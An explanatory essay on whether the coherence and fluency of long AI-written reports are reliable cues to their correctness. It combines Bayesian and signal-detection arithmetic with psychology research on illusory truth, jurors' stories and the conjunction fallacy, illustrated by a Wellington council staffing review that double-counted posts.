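# Coherence as a misleading cue when people and AI systems judge long AI-produced work

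## Coherence, correctness and the job of reviewing finished AI work

People who review long AI-written documents can rarely check every claim, so they judge partly by how well a document reads and how well its parts fit together. Psychologists can help answer whether these qualities are a good guide to correctness, because they have long studied how ease of reading affects belief. The question also matters to AI safety researchers, who are preparing for AI systems whose supervisors cannot easily check their work.

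Suppose a reviewer has an hour for a forty-page report, written by an AI system, on how many staff a city council needs. The prose is orderly, the chapters build up to the number given in the summary, and the recommendations follow from it. But the number is wrong because the system counted some posts twice. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that carefully reading a story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes. At that pace, forty pages of 400 words each take between 48 and 96 minutes, which leaves the reviewer little or no time to check anything.

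Something similar happened in Wellington, New Zealand. In November 2025, RNZ (2025) reported on a review of the city council by the consultancy Deloitte. Judging by how many full-time employees there were for every 1,000 households, Deloitte concluded that the council had 330 surplus staff. Removing them would cut the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of $33.9 million. According to Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, it later emerged that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used employment data that was three years old. The mayor, Andrew Little, claims that AI wrote a significant amount of the $435,000 report, but the double counting would matter just as much if a person had written all of it.

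The published figures are consistent with each other. The saving divided by the number of posts is about $103,000, which looks like a plausible cost for one job. If Deloitte calculated the percentage and the saving from the head count, any error in the head count passed into both, and a reader comparing the three figures would find no mismatch. Someone had to compare the head count with the council's own staff and vacancy lists to catch the mistake.

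### Fluency, coherence and correctness

Fluency is how easily a reader can process a text. Short words, a clear typeface or a familiar subject can all increase it. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together. The two often occur together, but a proof in dense notation can be coherent and slow to read, and a page of easy sentences can wander from topic to topic. *Beyond Readability*, a study of medical texts for laypeople, notes that the same text may seem well connected to one reader and poorly connected to another, because every text leaves gaps that readers fill from what they know.

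Researchers usually distinguish local from global coherence. Hoffman, Loginova and Russell (2018), in *Poor coherence in older people's speech*, define local coherence as the degree to which adjoining utterances relate meaningfully to one another, and global coherence as the degree to which each utterance relates to the topic under discussion. *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities* (2015) describes global coherence as also involving relations between remote spans across a whole text, and treats local coherence as a prerequisite for it. In the staffing report, checking global coherence would include comparing the total in the summary with the table on page 31. A reviewer in a hurry will notice a clumsy transition between two sentences much sooner than a mismatch between those figures.

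A text can meet every condition for coherence and still be false. *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023), a collection of machine-generated stories with human coherence ratings, adopts three conditions from the linguist Tanya Reinhart. The sentences must connect formally with one another (cohesion), they must bear on the topic (relevance), and it must be possible for all of them to be true in the same world (consistency), which need not be the actual one. A report can say without contradiction that a council has 330 surplus staff, even if the real council has no such surplus.

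Definitions of coherence vary. Maimon and Tsarfaty also let their raters mark a sentence as incoherent when it conflicted with what the raters knew about the world, so their ratings partly measure correctness. A narrower definition, which covers only how well the parts of a text fit together, works better for asking whether coherence is evidence of correctness, because the wider one already includes some correctness.

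Correctness means that the claims are true and, where the work is an argument or a proof, that the steps are valid. A forty-page report contains hundreds of claims, and a few will be slightly wrong in ways that don't matter. For the arithmetic below, a report counts as correct if its central findings are right and wrong otherwise. This is crude, but it matches the decision many reviewers face, whether to accept the report or send it back.

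Reviewers usually receive the final report, paper, proof or answer without the logs, code, failed attempts and data behind it. In the staffing example, anyone who opened the spreadsheet could see the double counting, but the forty pages don't include the spreadsheet.

The difficulty grows as AI systems take on work that their reviewers could not have done themselves. Scalable oversight methods aim to let weaker or less informed judges supervise AI systems on work they could not easily check alone. Bowman and colleagues describe the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in a person's place. Methods differ in how much the judge sees beyond the finished work.

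### What coherence is worth as evidence

A cue is an observable feature that a judge uses to infer something unobservable. Coherence is a cue to correctness in the way that a cough is a cue to a chest infection, and the same arithmetic applies to both. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the cue appears in correct work than in incorrect work. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, then gives the amount by which the cue should move a judge:

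posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a report is correct before the reviewer considers its coherence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the reports reaching a reviewer are correct, and that 90% of correct reports are coherent but only 30% of wrong ones are. The prior odds are 7 to 3, and the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 21 to 3, or 7 to 1. A coherent report therefore has an 87.5% probability of being correct, up from 70%, so coherence is a useful cue in this example.

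Nearly every report may read well if language models can write coherently around a wrong number as easily as around a right one. If the prior stays at 70%, and 98% of correct reports and 90% of wrong ones are coherent, the likelihood ratio falls to 98/90, about 1.09. The probability that a coherent report is correct is then about 72%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from its coherence. The table shows both cases for 1,000 reports, of which 700 are correct and 300 wrong.

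| | Wrong reports often read badly | Nearly all reports read well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports that are coherent | 630 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Wrong reports that are coherent | 90 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Likelihood ratio of coherence | 3 | 1.09 |
| Chance that a coherent report is correct | 87.5% | about 72% |
| Likelihood ratio of incoherence | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an incoherent report is correct | 25% | about 32% |

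In the bottom rows, where nearly all reports read well, coherence barely changes the probability that a report is correct, but incoherence still lowers it from 70% to about 32%. Incoherence can therefore remain a useful warning even when coherence is no longer reassuring. When 98% of correct reports and 90% of wrong ones are coherent, a correct report is only slightly more likely than a wrong one to be coherent. But 2% of correct reports and 10% of wrong ones are incoherent, so a wrong report is still five times as likely as a correct one to be incoherent.

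A reviewer who treats incoherence as a warning sign will catch 210 of the 300 wrong reports if wrong reports often read badly, but only 30 if nearly all reports read well. In the second case, the reviewer will usually be right to worry about a muddled report but will still let 270 wrong reports through. If 98% of wrong reports were coherent, the same share as correct reports, both likelihood ratios would be exactly 1 and incoherence would no longer be a warning sign.

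Cue validity is how well a cue separates correct work from incorrect work. It depends on the population of texts, and it can change even when the texts look the same. For example, a reviewer might have learned the job when wrong reports often read badly, but now receive reports that nearly all read well. If the reviewer still treats a coherent report as 87.5% likely to be correct out of habit, when the right figure is about 72%, then about 28% of the coherent reports are wrong, more than twice the 12.5% the reviewer expects.

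Combining cues makes this worse. Someone might notice that a report is coherent, then that its tables are tidy, and multiply the odds by 3 each time, reaching 21 to 1, or about 95%. The second multiplication is valid only if tidy tables add information beyond coherence. For example, among wrong reports, the coherent ones should be no more likely than the others to have tidy tables. If one careful writing process produces both features, the tables add little or nothing, and the figure should stay near 87.5%.

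### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to accept

A reviewer who must accept or reject each report can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The report is correct | The report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Correct acceptance | False positive |
| Reviewer rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong reports that the reviewer accepts. People easily confuse it with the share of accepted reports that are wrong. When nearly all reports read well, a reviewer who accepts every coherent report has a false positive rate of 90% (270 of 300), but only 28% of the accepted reports are wrong (270 of 956). The 28% looks tolerable mainly because most of the reports reviewed were correct.

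Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to read the table. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it for people who receive advice from an AI system, and they separate two quantities. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Response bias is the general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality, and "readiness to accept" is a plainer name for it. The standard formulas are

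d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of correct outputs that the person accepts, F is the false positive rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting.

Someone who accepts 80% of correct reports and 40% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.1, and so does someone who accepts 90% and 57%. The two are equally good at telling correct reports from wrong ones, but the second is more willing to accept reports in general (c is about −0.7, against −0.3 for the first), and so accepts more correct reports and more wrong ones.

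A rise in average approval doesn't by itself show that reviewers are judging better. If reviewers accept 70% of correct reports and 40% of wrong ones, they will approve 61% of a batch of 700 correct and 300 wrong reports. Suppose that a year later they approve 72% of a batch with the same mix. They may have improved, and now accept 90% of correct reports and 30% of wrong ones. Or they may accept 75% and 65%, which would make them much worse at telling the two apart. The approvals include 90 wrong reports in the first case and 195 in the second. Approval can also rise because the work got better. If 90% of the reports were correct, the original reviewers would approve 67% with no change in how they judge.

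People can become more suspicious without getting better at judging what is true. *Bad News* is an online game meant to teach people to recognise fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites a meta-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that in all but two cases the game made players more likely to call headlines false but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

How confident a reviewer should be before accepting a report depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. If accepting a wrong report does three times as much harm as sending back a sound one, the reviewer should accept only when the probability of correctness is above 75%. In the example where wrong reports often read badly, coherence raises that probability from 70% to 87.5%, which is enough to accept. Where nearly all reports read well, coherence raises it only to 72%, and the reviewer needs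 some other reason to accept.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for people checking AI-written statements for errors. Their threshold for rejecting a statement should depend on how common errors are and on how good or bad it is to accept or reject a correct statement, and to accept or reject a wrong one. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, which includes this kind of checking. If candidates got credit only for the errors they caught, someone who objected to everything would score well. The test therefore also includes true but surprising statements, and rejecting one counts against the candidate. A fair test of reviewers likewise needs both correct and wrong reports, each independently established as such, with a separate acceptance rate for each kind.

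## How ease of reading raises judged truth

People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, an effect psychologists have studied since the 1970s. A reviewer can therefore become readier to accept a report for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. The usual explanation is that things such as clear print, familiar words or an earlier encounter with a statement make it easy to process, and the reader feels this ease, often without knowing where it came from. On this explanation, readers who have to decide whether the statement is true, and know little about the subject, take the feeling as a sign of truth.

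The third step is often reasonable. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, point out that ease and familiarity suggest we have heard a claim before, and that having heard it is some reason to believe it, because people mostly try to say true things. But bold print or a psychologist's list of trivia can produce the same feeling, and then the feeling is not evidence that the claim is true. Psychologists call the mistake of treating it as evidence anyway misattribution.

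### The repetition experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that repeat statements. People first see a list of claims, usually while doing an unrelated task. Later they rate the truth of claims in a second list, which mixes claims from the first with new ones. The illusory truth effect is the difference between their ratings of repeated and new claims.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, ran a typical experiment of this kind online. Participants rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, such as one about the gestation period of a giraffe, and saw each statement between one and nine times. A week later they rated the truth of these and 50 new statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The 51 people in the final analysis gave the new statements an average of 3.76 and the repeated ones 4.49. Each statement was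 new for some participants and repeated for others, so the gap can't be due to the statements themselves. Truth ratings rose most when people saw a statement for the second time, and each further repetition added less. The gains shrank in the same way in a second experiment with up to 27 showings.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated an average effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

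Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), with a small adjustment for sample size. If ratings follow a normal curve, a g of 0.37 means that people rate the average repeated statement higher than about 64% of new statements, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. In Hassan and Barber's experiment, where participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.65, a g of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale. The actual gap was three times as large, perhaps partly because most of the repeated statements had appeared several times, whereas Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed statements more than once before the test.

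The correction matters because the effects in small studies were suspiciously large. If researchers published everything, the results of small studies would scatter widely around the true value, and some would show no effect. Ye and colleagues found few small studies with weak or negative results, which suggests that some stayed unpublished. An earlier review had found statistically significant results in 96% of studies of the effect. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues modelled how effect sizes grow as studies get less precise, and estimated the effect in a very precise study. They caution that this method becomes less accurate when studies differ greatly, as these do.

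The second decimal place of the average is unreliable for other reasons too. Ye and colleagues had to estimate missing standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effect sizes, and the average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did so. They also had some concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mainly because researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, though the effects in these studies didn't differ significantly from those in the rest. These problems don't make it likely that the average effect is zero.

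The effect varies a lot between experiments, however. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45 around the mean of 0.37. If they follow a normal curve, about four in five are above zero, and a new experiment of a randomly chosen design could have a true effect from about −0.5 to 1.25. Part of this variation is expected, because in some of the experiments researchers told people which statements were false.

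Repetition seems to make false statements more believable by about as much as true ones. Ye and colleagues report average effects of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the difference wasn't significant after they controlled for other features of the studies. In signal detection terms, repetition mainly makes people more willing to accept statements and doesn't change how well they tell true from false. Suppose someone accepts 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones. If repetition makes all of them seem 0.37 standard deviations truer, the same person will accept 73% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones. Discrimination (d′) stays at about 0.5, but the false positive rate rises by 15 percentage points.

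### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The largest differences come from what happens when people first encounter a statement. The table gives averages from Ye and colleagues, which are not adjusted for other differences between the studies.

| At the first encounter | Average g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
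| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| There was no cue to truth or falsity | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| The statement appeared for 5 seconds or less | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 77 |
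| The statement appeared for more than 5 seconds | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.63 | 92 |
| People read at their own pace | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 179 |

People who judge a statement's truth when they first see it are much less affected by seeing it again. One explanation is that judging the statement makes them search for what they know, so they rely less on how easy it is to read. This protection may not last, as Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it faded after about two days. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) tested a milder form of early doubt in *“Questioning” the truth effect*. People first read claims as questions, which reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

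Cues that a statement was false reversed the effect on average, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The kind of cue seems to matter. Telling people at the end of the first phase which statements were false produced a very large reversal (g = −1.12), while labelling statements as false or disputed left repetition with almost no effect (g = 0.04). This ranking is tentative because the two figures rest on seven and five effect sizes, respectively. The finding on presentation time is also tentative, because longer exposure went with a larger repetition effect in the main analysis, but the difference was no longer significant when Ye and colleagues filled in missing data with the highest plausible values.

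General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, whether people got them before first seeing the statements or before the test. The time people had to decide at the test also made no detectable difference. These results suggest that telling a reviewer at the end to be careful would help little, and that having the reviewer assess each claim on first reading it would be better.

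### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but people may also remember it or come to believe it. Mikell and Powell tested whether exposure changes beliefs by measuring its effect on related statements. One of the statements they showed people was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Anyone who came to believe it should be less inclined to believe that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003, which is true. In three preregistered experiments with 1,020 participants in total, exposure to statements like this shifted ratings of other statements that followed from them or conflicted with them. Ease of reading can't readily explain why a statement people have never seen would seem less true. So the repetition effect is probably not due to fluency alone, and a cleaner test of fluency has to make statements easier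 to read without repeating them.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) used colour to vary how easy statements were to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easier statements true more often than expected by chance, and the harder ones true at about the chance rate.

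The effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency*, put it at d = 0.13 (d is similar to g), about a third of the corrected average for repetition. The later estimates they list from other laboratories range from 0.12 to 1.65, which is too wide to inspire much confidence.

Aktepe and Heck made the most recent replication attempt in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (2025). They ran two online experiments based on a 2008 study in which a sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements had raised judged truth. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they didn't judge those statements truer, whether or not the switch was unexpected. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of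 colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

Judgments of truth may depend more on how easily people understand the content than on how easily they see the words. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, repeated the content of trivia statements in different words, so that the meaning was familiar but the sentence looked new. They also displayed the statements in high or low contrast. Some participants judged truth and others judged how attractive the statements looked. Repeated content had more influence on judgments of truth, and contrast had more influence on judgments of attractiveness. If this holds for longer texts, a plain explanation should do more for a report's credibility than a good typeface.

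Researchers can also change a statement's form by rewording it while keeping its meaning. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and replaced one rhyming word in each with a synonym ("Woes unite enemies"). Sixty students each saw ten sayings in their rhyming form and twenty in a changed form, and rated how accurately each saying described human behaviour on a scale from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two kinds of changed version averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When asked afterwards whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, all 60 students said no.

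The students rated the rhyming and non-rhyming versions as equally easy to understand, which counts against an explanation based on fluency. But ease of processing might differ in ways people don't report. Blohm, in *Rhyme as reason*, tested this by tracking the eye movements of 54 people as they read Dutch couplets with and without the rhyme. The readers found the rhyming couplets more meaningful but didn't read them faster overall. Differences in reading time on the rhyming words explained only about 11% of the variation in the rhyme's effect on perceived meaning. Fluency may therefore be part of the explanation for rhyme, but Blohm's readers rated meaning, not truth.

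McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found the rhyme effect again in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), and it shrank when they told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. Later results on similar effects have been mixed. PsyPost describes experiments on sayings with a mirrored structure, like "all for one, one for all". People judged them slightly more accurate than paraphrases in the first study, but not in the second. According to FORRT's replication database, *Less is more?* found that people believe "A is more than B" more readily than "B is less than A", and attributed the difference to fluency. In the one replication FORRT lists, people found the "more" wording truer in most of the studies, but FORRT records the outcome as mixed for the original claim about fluency.

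The evidence that repetition raises judged truth is therefore much stronger than the evidence that legibility or elegant wording does. Wording can probably affect judged truth, but the effect may not be close to 0.37 standard deviations, and fluency may not always be the reason.

### When ease is a good guide

Trusting ease can be reasonable. On the learned-cue account, people use fluency to judge truth because experience has taught them that the two go together. Silva and colleagues summarise the argument, made by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach among others. Speakers usually say what they believe to be true, and a fact has only one true version but many false ones, so people meet the true version more often than any particular false one. People also respond faster to true statements than to false ones, which suggests that true statements are easier to process.

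A small calculation shows how strong the cue can be. Suppose that 60% of people who name the year of an invention get it right, and that the other 40% are spread evenly over eight wrong years, 5% each. A year named by one person has a 60% chance of being right. If two people answer independently, the probability that both are right is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the probability that both name the same wrong year is 8 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 2%. So when two people name the same year, it is right 36 times out of 38, or about 95% of the time.

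The calculation depends on the two people being independent. If the second copied the first, the repetition adds nothing and the probability stays at 60%. In a laboratory, the experimenter repeats statements whether or not they are true, so repetition carries no information there either. The same goes for a staffing report that mentions 330 surplus posts in its summary, third chapter and conclusion. The figure becomes more familiar each time, but all three mentions come from one calculation.

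If people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth, they should also be able to learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood, and Unkelbach showed in 2007 that they can. As Silva and colleagues describe it, he asked people to judge statements whose truth was easy to determine, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them whether they were right. The true statements were always in low contrast and the false ones in high contrast. He then gave them statements that were difficult to judge, without feedback, and they judged the low-contrast ones true more often. In another of his experiments, people who had learned from colour to associate fluency with falsehood later judged new statements truer than repeated ones.

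Silva and colleagues found limits to this retraining. People learned to treat colour contrast as a sign of falsehood more easily than repetition. Distrust learned for colour contrast also didn't carry over to repetition. When the researchers trained people on colour alone and then varied both, people distrusted the high-contrast statements but still trusted the repeated ones.

Unkelbach's participants also got immediate feedback on whether each judgment was right, which reviewers often lack. A reviewer whose old experience no longer applies to AI-written reports needs similar feedback but may not get it. The Wellington staffing review was unusual because someone found the error and the press reported it.

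### From trivia to forty-page reports

Few of these experiments resemble reviewing. Most use single statements that researchers chose because people were unlikely to know whether they were true. The participants are often students or online workers with little reason to care about the answer. A reviewer, by contrast, may know the subject, has a reason to find mistakes, and can go back and check.

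Knowledge and motivation may reduce the repetition effect less than one would hope. Ye and colleagues cite some studies in which it persisted when researchers paid people for accuracy, and others in which it persisted when people already knew the relevant facts. But the average effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for standard statements (0.41), perhaps because people are more wary of social media posts. A reviewer who has learned to be wary of AI-written reports might show a smaller effect for the same reason.

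Reviewers also read in order to judge, and repetition had the least effect (0.10) when people read that way. But this should protect reviewers only on claims they stop to assess. A reviewer with an hour for forty pages will read most sentences without deciding whether they are true, which is closer to passive reading, where the average effect was 0.47.

Repetition inside a document can also lower belief. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who put the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. More repetitions made the claim seem truer, but they also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief and hid the gain. A consultant's report that repeats its main recommendation might arouse the same suspicion, though trivia lists rarely do.

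Finally, ease may raise judged truth only when people can compare easier claims with harder ones. A photograph that shows the subject of a claim can make the claim seem truer even if it provides no evidence. Newman, Garry, Unkelbach and colleagues (2015) found that this effect disappeared when each person saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them. For repetition, Ye and colleagues found only five effect sizes from designs of this sort. The average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the effect of repetition also disappears. If prose works the same way, a well-written AI report would benefit most when it arrives among clumsier ones, and a reviewer who receives only well-written reports might get little or no extra push towards accepting them.

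## How a connected account raises confidence, and when it should

A long report persuades partly because its sentences explain and support one another. Psychologists have found that people grow more confident when evidence forms a connected account, even when the connections add no information. Philosophers have asked when such connections should raise confidence, and the answer depends largely on how the account became connected.

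### The same evidence told as a story

Each witness at a trial knows only part of what happened, and jurors may hear the two sides' versions of one event days apart. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argue that jurors cope by building a story in which events give people goals, and people act on those goals, with consequences. Jurors then choose the verdict that best matches the story, without going back to the individual pieces of evidence. Psychologists call this theory the story model.

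According to the model, jurors are more confident when their story is complete, consistent and plausible, and less confident when a rival story is also good. Pennington and Hastie call these three qualities together "coherence". Their term covers more than how well the parts of a text fit together, because jurors judge plausibility by comparing the story with what happens in the real world.

In earlier experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors often claimed to have heard sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, including some that nobody had presented. Such false memories don't always affect a verdict. In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, Xie (2026) reanalysed data from 275 mock jurors who had heard false details during a simulated deliberation, and found clearer effects on their memory of the trial than on their judgments. Jurors might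 also decide first and then construct a story to justify the decision.

Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories influence verdicts by making some stories easier to build than others. They played 130 college students a recording of 100 sentences summarising a real murder trial, 50 for the prosecution and then 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The table gives the share of students who chose a guilty verdict.

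| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The order of the sentences changed the conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points. If each of the four groups had about 32 students, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 26 to 68 points, so its size is uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for it.

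Students who heard both sides in story order were also more confident than the rest, whichever verdict they chose. All the students heard the same 100 sentences, so the extra confidence didn't come from extra evidence. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this result, and it seems to conflict with the idea that a good rival story lowers confidence. Perhaps well-organised evidence makes people feel that they understand a case, and they treat that feeling as a reason to be certain.

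A story may still help people judge well. In *Diverging Decisions*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) cite research in which mock jurors were more confident, and decided more in line with the weight of the evidence, when they heard the evidence as a story than when they heard it item by item. But in a trial the other side can tell its own story, while someone reviewing a single report usually gets one well-ordered account and, at best, scattered reasons to doubt it. In the experiment's closest condition to this, only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and 78% of students convicted.

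Hastie and Pennington conclude in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors pay too little attention to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference, because a consistent and plausible story sways them. They note that their research mostly concerns ordinary criminal trials, and that a few mock jurors didn't reason as the story model describes. A staffing report has fewer motives and actions than a murder trial, so the order of its contents could have a smaller effect.

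### Why added detail can seem to make an account likelier

Causes and motives make a story more coherent, but each is another thing that could be wrong. The probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of either one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, because whenever both are true, each one is true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging the combination more probable than one of its parts. Their best-known example describes a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

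Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric means of the estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

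They ran a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14% probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated a 0.47% probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, more than three times as high.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Some of the error may lie in the answers to the shorter question, because people who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland would see few ways for relations to break down, whereas the longer version supplied one. When a report offers a cause for its main finding, it likewise gives the reader a way the finding could have come about, and the reader has no version without the cause to compare it with.

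People can find a combination of details more probable when one detail helps to explain another. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. The share fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, which doesn't help to explain the heart attack as his own age would.

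Critics have objected that people may misread these questions, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the simpler option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, but 57% still rated the combination as more likely. When students were asked which statement they would bet on, 56% chose the combination. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the original statements, 36% made the error. It also becomes much rarer when the question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities. The 85% therefore overstates how often people reason this way, but misreading doesn't account for all of the effect.

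The more claims a report makes, the less likely it is that all of them are true. If an argument depends on ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. But a reviewer will often care more about whether the central finding is right, and a well-supported detail can make that more likely. For example, payroll records showing that a council hired 300 people last year would be some evidence that it has surplus staff. An unsupported guess that managers had been hiring to protect their budgets would make the account more coherent without adding any evidence.

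### Confidence from redundant evidence

People also gain confidence when several pieces of evidence agree, even if the pieces largely repeat one another. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, asked people to predict students' average grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that scores were highly correlated in one pair and uncorrelated in the other. Participants were more confident predicting from the correlated pair, although the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions.

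A formula gives the size of the loss. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the best combination of the two has a correlation of R with grades, where

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

If r is 0.4 and the tests are uncorrelated, R is about 0.57. If the tests correlate at 0.8, R falls to about 0.42, barely better than using one test.

Kahneman and Tversky call people's high confidence in such fallible judgments the illusion of validity. The illusion often persists even when people know about the problem. In their example, interviewers feel sure about a candidate while knowing that interviews predict performance poorly. If the percentage cut and the saving in the Wellington report were derived from the number of surplus posts, the three figures are as redundant as tests with a correlation of 1. In that case, a reader who feels surer after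 seeing all three has made the same mistake as the participants.

### How a conclusion changes the evidence for it

In coherence-based reasoning, as people begin to favour a conclusion based on the evidence, that conclusion also changes how strong each piece of evidence seems to them.

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured this with an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company, had gone bankrupt after an investor named Smith posted a negative message about it online, and was suing him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message had caused the collapse and whether the internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

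Before hearing about the case, 54 students rated statements on similar questions, each in a separate setting, from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the corresponding arguments. Holyoak and Simon set aside six students whose verdict went against their preliminary leaning. Of the other 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet 75% of the 48 rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. If one verdict was better than the other, at least 22 of these students chose the worse one.

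The students' ratings had moved apart. On a scale where positive numbers favour Quest, students who would later side with Quest began at an average of 0.37, and those who would side with Smith began at −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Students also came to see the disputed points as connected. Of the 21 possible pairs among the six points and the verdict, the number with a significant positive correlation rose from 2 to 20.

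Holyoak and Simon tested whether students were only defending a verdict they had already given. They told some students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and collected ratings in the meantime. Those ratings had already shifted, which suggests that the shift is part of how people reach a decision.

Holyoak and Simon explain the shift with a network model. Each claim or verdict is a point in the network with some level of acceptance. Claims that support one another raise each other's levels, and rival claims lower each other's. The links work in both directions, so a favoured verdict also raises the claims that support it. The network settles when one side has high levels and the other has low ones, even if the two sides began nearly equal.

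Their third experiment varied only the description of Smith's character. One group read that he had a history of constructive criticism, and another read that he had a history of harming companies. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. The description also shifted ratings of whether Smith's message was well-founded, whether it had caused the collapse and whether he had broken a company rule.

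Some of this reasoning is good, because an honest critic is more likely to have posted a well-founded message. The critic's character has no obvious bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, and the groups' views on that didn't differ by a statistically significant amount. The third experiment is therefore weaker evidence of irrational shifts than the first, in which opinions on all six points moved towards the verdict.

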